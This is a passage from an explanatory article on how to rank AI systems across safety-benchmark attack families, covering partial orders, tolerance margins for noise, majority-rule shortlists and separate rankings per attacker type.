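A partial order keeps that information because it ranks one system above another only if the first is no worse in any attack family and better in at least one. A ranks above C, and B cannot be ranked against either. A stays above C whatever positive weights a buyer gives the families.

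However, a partial order leaves many pairs unranked. The rule orders only 9 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models with complete results in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Six models have no model above them, including Grok 4.20, which had the worst score on three of the four tests. Adding attack families leaves more pairs unranked. If the rankings from six families were unrelated, one system in a pair would beat the other in all six only about 3% of the time.

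Noise further reduces the number of pairs in which one model leads in every family. A's true lead over C is about five points in every family, but with the prompt counts in the invented table, A would lead in all six observed results in only about half of tests. A practical rule should therefore allow a small margin, such as "no more than five points worse in any family".

When no system beats all the others, the majority rule can provide a shortlist instead. *Beyond Arrow* recommends the smallest group in which every member beats every system outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests, 40 gave a full consistent ranking and 21 more had a single winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of systems.

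Before making the shortlist, it helps to remove any system that a partial order places below another. In Zhang and Hardt's four-system example, the shortlist contains all four systems, even though System 4 is worse than System 2 on every task.

### Separate rankings by threat

Another option is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of attacker. Defence A then ranks first against fixed prompts, and defence B ranks first against attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Leaving out any one attack family changes neither ranking, because within each group the same defence does better against every family.

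Evaluators need to fix the groups before they see the results, for the same reason as in subgroup analysis. Each group also needs enough attack families to support its own ranking. B ranks first against responsive attackers based on only two families, and a third could change that.
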